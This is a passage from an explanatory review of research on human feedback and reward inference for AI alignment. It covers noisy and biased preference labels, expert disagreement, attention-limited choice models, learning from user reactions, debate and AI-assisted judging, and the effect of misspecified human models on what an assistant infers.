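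Inconsistent annotators distort the training signal more if their ratings also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract gives 13 points as the effect of dropping annotators, but in the analysis that figure is the gap between the two halves. Dropping the whole less consistent half would raise the average by only about half as much.

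Some of this lean may come from the scale. A person who scores nearly every prompt above 90 has little room to be inconsistent, so the "consistent" half will include people who find almost everything harmful. Their steadier ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

### Defending the answer they rejected

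People may also lose track of a choice soon after making it. In experiments on *choice blindness*, psychologists ask someone to choose between two faces, then show them the rejected face and ask why they chose it. Most people miss the switch and give reasons for a choice they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a similar test with 50 people doing an ordinary RLHF task online. Participants chose the better of two AI answers and explained their choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer under a heading that labeled it as their choice.

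People noticed the swap in only 18 of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 participants never noticed. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

This is weaker evidence against preference labels than it may seem. The answers were switched after participants chose, so the labels still recorded their own choices. The page also showed only one answer, so noticing the switch depended partly on remembering unfamiliar text. But the experiment does undermine one possible safeguard, having annotators explain their choices. Explanations of switched answers were about as long as explanations of answers the participants had actually chosen, and took about as long to write. The participants also agreed with the dataset's existing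 labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### Experts who disagree

Experts should at least have opinions, but they may disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented mental-health messages. After a 90-minute session practising with the scales together, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm.

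The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the scores that reflects differences between the answers rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. But the answers were fairly similar in quality, and when answers differ little, even modest disagreement between raters produces a low correlation. The psychiatrists' average scores were 4.2, 3.8 and 3.6, and a typical score was only about half a point from the average of the three.

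The psychiatrists disagreed widely, however, about whether answers were clear about the limits of AI. One of them gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5. A colleague gave 170 answers a 4, and this psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a good score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeing a professional.

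Averaging their scores gives 3, which represents neither view. Raters would probably agree more if the rubric stated whether the reminder is required, but someone would have to decide that, and the same disagreement would arise in writing the rubric. The raters disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where mistakes could be most serious, and least about answers on ADHD. With only three raters, the study can show that experts may disagree for principled reasons, but not how often they do.

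### What a close vote means

Even people who would agree after careful thought may not have time for it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The log odds of choosing answer A over answer B become

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Δ is how much better A is than B on careful reflection. β has the same role as the rationality parameter, but here it measures how much of that difference people notice, and it can vary between pairs of answers. η is a bias unrelated to quality, such as a habit of picking the first answer.

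Suppose η is 0 and 62% of people prefer A. The answers may be close in quality and easy to compare (Δ = 0.5, β = 1), or A may be far better in a way that few people notice (Δ = 5, β = 0.1). Both give log odds of 0.5, so the votes look the same. A standard reward model is trained as if the first explanation were true. In the second case, B might be a fluent answer with a serious error, and the model would learn to penalize the error only slightly.

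When attention varies between pairs, a reward model can get the order wrong even though the majority is right on every pair. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B 1 and C 0. Perhaps A and C are both long and similar in style, so people struggle to tell them apart, while C's faults are obvious next to the shorter B. One choice of numbers gives the following votes.

| Pair | True difference | β | Log odds | Vote for the better answer |
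|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so if A scores 0.4 above B and B scores 2 above C, A must score 2.4 above C. But the votes imply a gap of only 0.4 between A and C, so the model's scores can only approximate the three gaps in the votes.

C's score is fixed at 0, and a and b are the scores of A and B. If each pair is equally common and the log odds are fairly small, the Bradley-Terry fit is close to least squares, which minimises (a − b − 0.4)² + (a − 0.4)² + (b − 2)². Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 0.8 and 2b − a = 1.6, so a is about 1.07 and b is about 1.33. The exact fit gives about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. Both fits rank B first because B's easy win over C outweighs A's two narrow wins.

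More votes of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong order. Counting majorities would put A first in this example, but that also fails if η is large enough to reverse a majority. Xing proves that votes alone can't separate the three quantities. With suitable values of η, any ranking is consistent with any set of votes.

### The price of inattention

Suppose a developer knows that η is 0 and only wants to find out which of two answers is better. If δ is the size of the difference between them and βδ is small, the chance of a vote for the better answer is about ½ + βδ/4. After n votes, the better answer is expected to have about nβδ/4 votes more than half, while the random variation in its count is about √n/2. The number of votes needed for this lead to exceed the variation by a given factor is proportional to 1/(β²δ²), so halving β quadruples it.

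A majority vote needs about 42 people to be right 95% of the time when βδ = 0.5, and about 170 when βδ = 0.25. If β is 0, nobody notices the difference and no number of votes will reveal it. Xing shows that no other method of analysing the votes can avoid this relationship. Doubling the attention people give to the difference would help as much as collecting four times as many labels.

Attention of this kind can vary widely between people. Xing reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made more than 31,000 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to the same difference varied by a factor of six, so by the formula the least sensitive person would need about 36 times as many trials as the most sensitive to settle a fine distinction. People also took longer over close pairs, at 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 for the largest differences.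 Xing therefore suggests that annotation platforms record response times. This might identify true ties, but someone who overlooks a hidden error may answer quickly, and the bar experiment included no hidden errors.

Xing also tested the theory on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. If one score per model explains the votes, the log odds must sum to zero around every loop of models, apart from random variation. After dropping ties and pairs of models that were rarely compared, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in log odds unexplained. Chance alone would leave about 2.5% unexplained on average, and would leave at least 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

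So no single score per model fully explains these votes, though such scores account for nearly all the variation. The excess also shrinks when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Xing acknowledges that inattention may not be the cause. The votes combine many users and questions, and one model might beat another on poetry but lose to it on code. The result is consistent with the theory, but the test can't show that people overlook hidden differences between answers.

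### Reactions nobody asked for

Unlike annotators, ordinary users know what they wanted, and they react without being asked. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on these reactions, using WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of user messages repeated a request with feedback, such as asking for more detail, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction.

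A small Llama model rewrote the answer to take account of each piece of feedback. Training then pushed the model towards the rewritten answer and away from the original. An AI judge preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% afterwards. Ten people each compared 50 pairs of answers, and they preferred the trained model to the untrained one 73% of the time.

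The users' feedback accounts for only about 6 points of this 19.5-point gain, because a comparison model trained on answers that Llama wrote from scratch, without seeing any feedback, reached 46.3%. This may underestimate the effect of the feedback. The researchers had replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's, so the model rewrote different answers from the ones the users had commented on.

Raw feedback alone was of little use. The method gained 2.5 points on the researchers' user-based test without a quality filter and 23.4 points with one. The filter relied on reward models, which learn from preference labels, so users' reactions in this experiment supplemented annotators' judgements but did not replace them.

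Jin and colleagues trained on a fixed collection of conversations. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) asks what happens when a model trains every night on that day's reactions, for weeks or even a year. The study covers 127 runs with language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, all with simulated users. In most runs, the model shops for products in an online store. Each night it trains on the attempts that some judge accepted as successes, and a test then scores it out of 100.

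When attempts were judged by their true outcome, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. It reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two when the model judged its own work. Kongsilp then trained a separate small model to judge attempts by reading the user's reaction. An early version counted polite thanks as approval. In one case the model bought nothing for a simulated shopper, who thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt the top score. Three of the five runs with this version collapsed after the first night, having trained on one to three such failures.

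A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached by training on the true outcome. But clear verdicts were rare, and the model learned from only about two attempts a day. By day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, for reasons Kongsilp doesn't know, even though failures made up at most 10% of what they learned from.

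In another set of runs, the customer couldn't see whether the model had done the job, because the result was in a database. The judge read the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's completion rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Learning from true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, so bad feedback wasn't the only problem. But in Xing's terms, a customer who can't see the result has a β of 0, so reading her reactions more accurately can't reveal whether the model succeeded.

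The shopping results mostly concern one simple skill, finishing the purchase instead of browsing until time runs out. Kongsilp also wrote the rules for how the shoppers reacted, so the study can't show how often real people thank an assistant for a failure. It does show how quickly such thanks can ruin a small model that has little else to learn from.

### The case for noisy labels

The main reply to all this is that individual labels don't have to be good. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and a random 30% of all labels are reversed. A's share falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, but A still wins. In general, reversing a random fraction f of the labels multiplies the majority's lead by 1 − 2f. At 30%, the developer needs about six times as many labels to reach the same answer.

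Wu's other experiments broadly support this. Randomly reversing 16% of the preferences in a real dataset halved the average gap between a small reward model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. Halving the gap in a larger model took 33%. Even with 30% reversed, the small model ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly.

However, it matters which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the answers were closest, the small model changed its preferred answer in 40% of pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random (44%). Reversing the 30% where the answers differed most clearly changed only 23%. If annotators' errors are concentrated in close calls, as seems likely, reversing labels at random underestimates the damage. Wu found that some AI judges were more likely to accept a swapped choice when their preference had been weak, but didn't show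 that people do the same.

Several of the errors described above are also systematic. Less consistent annotators were more lenient about harm, one psychiatrist was stricter than another in most cases where they differed, and polite thanks made failures look like successes. Collecting more labels from the same people would repeat these errors instead of averaging them out.

Some of these problems matter less for RLHF, which usually asks for comparisons, whereas the psychiatrists and the PluriHarms annotators gave scores. A rater who is always one point stricter will still rank two answers in the same order, so the strictness doesn't affect the comparison. A developer can also fit separate parameters for each annotator. Neither remedy helps when raters look for different things, as the psychiatrists did, or when nobody sees the flaw. The remedies therefore work best for ordinary judgements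 of quality, where one answer is visibly better, and worst for subtle errors and contested values.

### Helping people judge

An AI might help people notice important things they would otherwise miss. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers was accurate. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of about five people was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

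On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers then tried ten forms of AI assistance. Showing people only search results and quoted evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which works out to about 85% on the sentences people judged. Also showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much, and they tended to follow it when it was wrong.

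In Xing's terms, the evidence raised β, while the AI's verdict acted more like η and pushed people towards an answer whether or not it was right. As raters became more practised, though, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate. A developer would have to keep testing whether the assistance still made raters more accurate.

Another approach is to have two AIs argue opposite sides while a person judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single AI consultant. When the consultant disagreed with the judge's existing view, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% overall, and from 65.5% to 52.6% among mainstream judges. The consultant also left 20.0% of mainstream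 judges more confident in wrong answers, compared with 9.9% after a debate. Debate seems to protect people from persuasive bad advice, but that doesn't necessarily make them reliable judges.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, likewise report that debate helps people correct themselves. If weaker AI models don't benefit in the same way, developers can't use them in place of people to test whether a form of help works.

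### A test that would settle it

These trials of assistance measured how accurate people's judgements were. Settling the dispute would require training models on those judgements and comparing the results. The experiment would need pairs of answers where researchers know which is better but the important difference is hard to spot, such as code with a planted security flaw. One group of annotators would compare the answers unaided, another would see evidence, and a third would watch a debate. The researchers would train a separate model on each group's labels and another on the correct labels, then repeat the training with two, four and eight times as many labels.

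If the model trained on unaided labels caught up with the one trained on the truth as the number of labels grew, the errors would be mostly random, and developers could reduce their effect by buying more labels. If it levelled off below, the errors would be systematic, and the other two groups would show whether help removes them. The experiment should run for months, since Jain and colleagues found that the value of assistance changes with practice. It should also account for the time the help takes, because evidence that doubles the time per label is worthwhile only if it improves the model more than doubling the number of labels would.

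No such test can settle questions of value, because there is no known truth to compare the answers with. Researchers could instead check whether people give the same answer weeks later and when the question is reworded, and whether those who disagree still do after seeing the same evidence and hearing each other's reasons. If their answers are stable but still differ, as the psychiatrists' interviews suggest they might, the labels are good measurements of different opinions. The developer must then decide whose opinion the AI should follow, because better labels won't resolve the disagreement.

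## What happens when the AI is wrong about how the person behaves?

Even an accurate signal misleads an AI that is wrong about why the person gave it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If it knew she had seen only the expensive pack, it would infer nothing about which pack she prefers.

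The robot's mistake is in its human model, its assumption about how a person acts given what she wants. Most systems assume noisy rationality, the formula with β. Psychologists have documented many ways people depart from it, so any such model will be somewhat wrong. If small errors were enough to ruin the robot's inference about the person's goal, the case for empowerment, which avoids inferring a goal, would be much stronger.

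### How much harm a small error can do

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the AI's model of a person can lead it to infer a badly wrong reward function. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones. For any human model, any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that margin in every situation and for every goal, but whose demonstrations mislead the AI. The squared distance between the goal parameters it infers and the true ones is more than half the largest possible.

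For example, suppose cooks who like hot food add about 6 grams of chilli, give or take a gram, and cooks who like mild food add about 2. The robot's model is right except that it misses one quirk. Once in 10,000 meals, a cook who likes hot food adds 2 grams to within a billionth of a gram. This hardly changes her behaviour, and the divergence between the model and her actual behaviour is only about 0.003 bits. But if the robot sees just one meal, with exactly that amount, it will conclude that she likes mild food. The correct conclusion is that she likes hot food, because a cook who likes mild food would almost never hit 2 grams so precisely.

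Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks must fall on the very actions in the data. They also give a condition that rules them out. For each action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against the goal parameter, must form a single hump whose downward curvature is at least some number c everywhere. As a cook's taste for heat increases, the chance that she adds a given amount of chilli may rise and then fall, but it may not rise again. The quirk breaks this rule, since adding exactly 2 grams is likely for mild tastes and again for hot ones. When the condition holds for both the real person and the model,

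$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde{\theta} - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here θ̃ is the inferred goal parameter, θ* is the true one, and D_KL is the divergence in natural-log units, averaged over the situations the person actually encounters.

Better human models therefore guarantee better inference, but the guarantee can be weak. It limits the squared error, so halving the limit on the error itself requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. The guarantee also weakens when people choose less carefully, which means a lower β. If someone chooses between two options whose rewards differ by θ, c is at most β²/4, so the factor 2/c is at least 8 when β = 1 and at least 200 when β = 0.2. Even a small error in the reward function can cause bad behaviour in a new environment that magnifies it.

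The experiments are more encouraging than the formula, because the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence in every case. In simulated grids, a person could walk to a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Some people underestimated the risk of slipping, and others cared too little about the future. In a version of Lunar Lander, the AI had to infer where the landing pad was from pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly.

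Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An AI that assumed they were near-perfect pilots misjudged where they were trying to land, but its estimate improved steadily as the researchers blended more of the imitated behaviour into its human model. This test was favourable because every blend moved the human model directly towards the correct one. Researchers who don't know the correct model may improve theirs less directly.

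### Some errors are harmless and others reverse the meaning

Getting β wrong can be harmless when the AI can rescale the whole reward function. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the AI assumes twice the person's real β, it infers rewards half as large. The robot that ruined the soup couldn't rescale its rewards because they were fixed.

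The AI's errors about what the person could have chosen can cancel out. Suppose she would make the same choice from either of two sets of options. Freedman and colleagues prove that mistaking the first set for the second then does exactly as much harm as the reverse mistake does good, so there is no harm on average if both mistakes are equally likely. In their simulations, the AI did worst when it assumed that the person had turned down an excellent option she never had, and in the extreme it inferred the opposite of the truth.

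A simple misunderstanding can make the AI wrong about how the person behaves. In one grid experiment, the simulated person assumes that a route must end at the square called the goal, because that is what the word means to people. Her best route there crosses lava. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several and assumes that she considered a route that avoids the lava and rejected it, so it learns a badly wrong reward function.

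People may also judge a situation by what it leads to, while the AI assumes they are judging the situation itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves how bad this can be in a three-state example. Suppose someone waiting at home has a 10% chance per step of getting a place in a restaurant queue. Waiting at home is worth 0 points, a step in the queue is worth −1, and the meal that follows is worth 10, after which she goes home. If she joins the queue whenever she can and then eats, she averages 0.75 points per step.

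Because queueing leads to a meal, she rates it 7.5 points above waiting at home. She rates eating 9.25 points above waiting at home. An AI that mistakes these ratings for rewards will keep her in the queue. It calculates that queueing earns 7.5 points per step, while eating sends her home for another long wait and lowers the average to 1.4. Her real score in the queue is −1 per step. Unlike the chilli quirk, this mistake requires no odd behaviour from the person, but it is also a large error in the AI's model of the person, so it doesn't contradict the bound.

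### What a short-sighted planner reveals

If the AI knows how a person departs from rationality, it can learn more from her mistakes than from perfect behaviour. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows this with a simulated person in a five-by-five grid containing a hole and two rewards, the larger worth 4. A rational planner goes round the hole to reach the larger reward whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing, so the AI can't learn the smaller reward's value from her route. A planner who looks only five steps ahead settles for the smaller reward when it is worth 1, but not when it is worth nothing. If the AI knows how far ahead she looks, it can work out the smaller reward's value from her route.

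The researchers repeated the test with a simulated driver who was merging into traffic and had one of four reward functions. The second column gives the typical (geometric mean) probability that the AI assigned to the correct reward function. The third column comes from a different inference method and shows how similar the inferred reward function was to the true one. A 1 means that both weigh everything in the same proportions.

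| Steps the driver plans ahead | Probability given to the true reward | Similarity of inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

With four candidates, the AI would be right 25% of the time by guessing. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, but those who planned fewer steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

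Random error can be informative for the same reason. Someone who always chooses the better of two dishes makes the same choice whether it is better by 1 or by 3. Someone with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so an AI that sees enough of her choices can infer the size of the gap from how often she errs. Chan and colleagues tried eight kinds of irrationality in randomly generated problems. At their most informative settings, seven of them led to better inference than perfect rationality did. Other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

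These advantages depend on the AI knowing the person's bias. When the AI assumed noisy rationality instead, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead may walk to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for her to consider. An AI that assumes she considered both will conclude that the nearby one is nearly as good or better.

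However, the AI often did much better when it knew the type of bias but not its strength than when it assumed noisy rationality. It also did better when it assumed that a person with a fixed horizon discounted the future too steeply, a different form of short-sightedness. This fits the result of Hong and colleagues, since a roughly right model is closer to the person's behaviour than noisy rationality is.

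The study used simulated people with one known bias each, whereas real people have several at once. Chan and colleagues explain that a test with real people would be hard to score. To check the AI's inference, the experimenters would need to know what each person really wanted. They could learn this only from the person's behaviour or answers, interpreted using their own model of how people behave.

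### Helping someone who is still finding out what she likes

A person who is still exploring departs from noisy rationality in another way, because her mistakes depend on what has happened to her so far. Suppose she knows that a café's soup is decent and tries its curry for the first time. The curry happens to be bad that day, so she goes back to soup. An assistant that orders whatever she has asked for most will then order soup every time, and she will never find out that the curry is usually better.

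*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* proves that this kind of assistant can get permanently stuck with a learner who always picks what has worked best so far. If the person already knows her tastes and errs only at random, the assistant makes a limited number of mistakes on average, however long they work together.

In the paper's experiments, a simulated person had 50 rounds to find the best of four options, each of which paid 1 point with an unknown probability. In each round she proposed an option, the assistant decided whether to follow her proposal, and only she saw whether the chosen option paid. The table shows how many points the assistant added compared with no help, first when it knew how she learned and then when it assumed that she already knew the best option but sometimes proposed another by mistake.

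| How the person learns | Right model | Learning ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with a few random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success and switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could still prove good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plans almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

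For four of the five learners, help from an assistant that ignored their learning was worse than no help. The near-perfect planner did slightly worse with help even when the assistant had the right model of her, because she needed no help and the training method only approximated the best assistant. In a variant where the assistant could act before the person did, an assistant with the right model first tried options on the person's behalf, then watched what the person chose, and finally kept to the option the person seemed to like best.

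The learner who switches after every failure does badly alone because she abandons good options after one piece of bad luck. But the assistant can always tell from her next proposal whether the last option succeeded. With the right assistant, she fell only 3.5 points short of always choosing the best option, close to the best unaided learner's shortfall of 3.2 points. As with the short-sighted planner, how much the assistant could learn from her behaviour mattered more than how well she did alone.

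An assistant can also be wrong about how someone learns. An assistant trained for the first learner in the table also helped the next three. Training for the near-perfect planner produced an assistant that made four of the five learners worse off, including the planner. None of these learners was a real person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) tries to recover the reward function itself from a learner's behaviour. It points out that the earlier theorems cover only assistance and rely on stronger assumptions about the person.

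*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows why a beginner can reveal more about her preferences than an expert. For example, two buttons might each dispense an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows the buttons are equivalent, so her choice between them reveals nothing about which fruit she likes. A beginner who gets an apple may press the same button again if she likes apples and try the other if she doesn't.

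The AI must account for the fact that the person is still learning. In a grid with 25 possible reward functions, Giles and Chan's AI began by giving each a probability of 4%. When it treated a learner as an expert, the probability of the right one had barely risen after 181 demonstrations. The learner's earliest demonstrations misled it most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them. When the AI modeled the person's learning, it could tolerate fairly large errors in its model of how the person learned.

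### Should the AI assume that it is being taught?

A pragmatic robot expects the person to teach it, while a literal robot assumes she acts as she would if she were alone. Milli and Dragan (2019) ask in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* which assumption is safer when the designer doesn't know whether people will teach.

In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. Suppose it starts with even odds that grass is allowed. A literal robot assumes that the person is acting as though alone and would take the pavement half the time if grass were allowed, so it lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pragmatic robot assumes that she is teaching and would have walked on the grass to show this if it were allowed, so it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. The literal robot learns too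 little if she was teaching, but it still moves in the right direction, whereas the pragmatic robot may become certain of something false if she wasn't.

Milli and Dragan prove a general version in three steps. Let H₀ be a person who acts as though alone and R₀ the literal robot, which is the best response to her. H₁ is a person who does at least as well with R₀ by teaching it, and R₁ is the pragmatic robot, the best response to H₁. If U is the pair's joint score, then

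$$U(R_1, H_1) \ge U(R_0, H_1) \ge U(R_0, H_0) \ge U(R_1, H_0)$$

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, the second because H₁ improves on H₀ when paired with R₀, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. A literal robot paired with a person who teaches therefore always does at least as well as a pragmatic robot paired with a person who doesn't.

The literal robot thus has the better worst case, but not necessarily the better average. Suppose the pragmatic robot scores 10 with people who teach and 4 with people who don't, while the literal robot scores 6 and 5. If half of people teach, the pragmatic robot averages 7 and the literal robot 5.5. The better choice depends on how many people teach and how harmful each mistake is, neither of which the theorem specifies.

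Milli and Dragan tested the theorem's prediction on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people walked through grids with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. Some played only for their own points. The others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would receive the learner's points as well as their own. As predicted, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people playing for themselves than the literal robot did with people trying to teach. With this second group, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one, but not significantly so.

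Part of the reason is that people who try to teach don't always teach the way the model predicts. Of the people who had a learner to teach, 70% behaved more like the model of a teacher than the model of someone acting alone. In simulations with this mix of behavior, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Even at 90%, the pragmatic robot would have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that the researchers didn't identify.

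A model that predicts a person's behavior better doesn't necessarily help a robot infer what she wants. Milli and Dragan prove this with an example that can be adapted to cooking. On three curry evenings, a cook reaches first for cumin twice and for an onion once. On six soup evenings, she reaches first for parsley four times and for an onion twice. A model with exactly these frequencies predicts her best. But if the robot starts each evening considering curry and soup equally likely, seeing her reach for an onion leaves the probability of soup at 50%. A less accurate model, in which she starts two thirds of her soups with an onion, raises it to 67%. That is closer to the truth, because two of the three onion evenings were soup evenings.

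The worse model does better only because the robot's prior is also wrong. The robot assumes soup and curry are equally likely, but the cook makes soup twice as often, and the model's error happens to offset this mistake. Still, real systems usually contain several errors at once, so the model that best predicts what Minecraft players do next may not be the best guide to what they want to build.

### A ceiling on literal interpretation

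A literal robot may be safer in the worst case, but Lazarski and Fisac show that it can leave a person unable to get what she wants. In their example, one block starts on top of another. The person places a third block and the robot places the fourth. She wants either a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

If she acts as though alone and wants the wide shape, she must place her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, the side and the top are equally good, so she chooses the side half the time. Let b be the robot's prior probability that she wants the wide shape. When a literal robot sees her place a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

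$$P(\text{wide} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1 - b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

With b = 0.25, this is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The robot still rates the tall shape as more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot rules out the wide shape, places its block at the side and completes the tall shape again, so she can't get the wide shape whatever she does. The same is true whenever 2b/(1 + b) is below ½, which happens when b is below ⅓.

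The ceiling exists because the one good move for the wide shape is also a good move for the tall one. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes she never makes a mistake. A lower β would only weaken the signal.

A pragmatic robot removes the ceiling by considering what she would do if she expected a literal robot that occasionally errs. Suppose each correctly placed block earns 1 point, each wrong one loses 1, and the literal robot chooses its move with β = 1. If she wants the tall shape, a block on top makes this clear to the robot, and the pair can expect 1.8 points. A block at the side leaves the robot less sure, and they can expect 1.2, so she should choose the top. If she wants the wide shape, she should choose the side, which earns 0.8 on average, compared with −0.2 for the top. A robot that expects her to reason this way reads a block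 on top as "tall" and a block at the side as "wide". If she places hers at the side, it places its own beside it.

The robot's confidence depends on how reliably she follows this reasoning. With b = 0.25, the formulas give the wide shape a probability of only about 40% if her β is 1, which is no better than the literal ceiling, but about 86% if her β is 5, and the probability approaches 100% as β grows. Her only reason to prefer the top for the tall shape is that the literal robot might err, so that reason weakens as she imagines a more reliable robot.

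The example also shows why the disagreement with Milli and Dragan matters. The table shows how often the pair builds the wrong shape when a quarter of people want the wide shape, nobody makes mistakes, and the robot knows both facts.

| | Person acts as though alone | Person thinks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 25% | 25% |
| Pragmatic robot | 37.5% | 0% |

The pragmatic robot fails with people who want the tall shape but happen to place their block at the side. It does better overall if more than a third of people think ahead. In the tile experiment, 70% of those asked to teach behaved more like teachers, compared with only about 10% of the others. These figures roughly suggest that the pragmatic robot would do better only if people knew it was interpreting their actions as messages.

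Lazarski and Fisac's reply to Milli and Dragan is more about how much control the person has than about average results. A pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what the person does than a literal one, even when its model of her is wrong. If she gets the wide shape by accident, she can put her block on top next time. With the literal robot, a person who wants the wide shape has no better move to learn.

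Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies, but only for games in which every goal has its own signal and sending it carries no penalty. No two goals can share a signal, so a cook with five possible actions could never single out one of ten dishes this way. The proof also assumes the limit in which both players are perfectly rational. They tested the method on the block example by calculation, without human subjects, so it is unknown whether people would work out which block means which shape.

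## Can simulated people stand in for real ones during training?

Cooperative training takes more practice than people can supply. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to ask users better questions, using up to 76,800 conversations. A typical round in their later test with people lasted about seven minutes. At that pace, people would have needed roughly 9,000 hours to play the user's part in training, so the researchers used a program instead. Most systems of this kind are trained with simulated users and interact with people only after training.

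The simplest stand-in is another copy of the AI. The usual warning against this is *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which found that agents trained with copies of themselves in the cooking game Overcooked coordinate badly with people. Suppose two cooks have to pass each other in a narrow kitchen. If both copies have learned to step to their own left, they never collide, so they never learn in training that a partner might step to the right. A person who steps to the right will block the way.

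Researchers want a stand-in that behaves like a person, but they disagree about how closely it must resemble one. An error in the stand-in does more damage than an ordinary error in a model of human behaviour, because the stand-in determines which situations the assistant practises in.

### A house that only one player can see

Laidlaw and colleagues built AssistanceZero to train an assistant on a much larger problem than those in earlier assistance games. They tested it in a simplified version of Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of cubes. Only the person sees the blueprint of a house laid over the empty site, so the assistant has to work out the design from what the person does.

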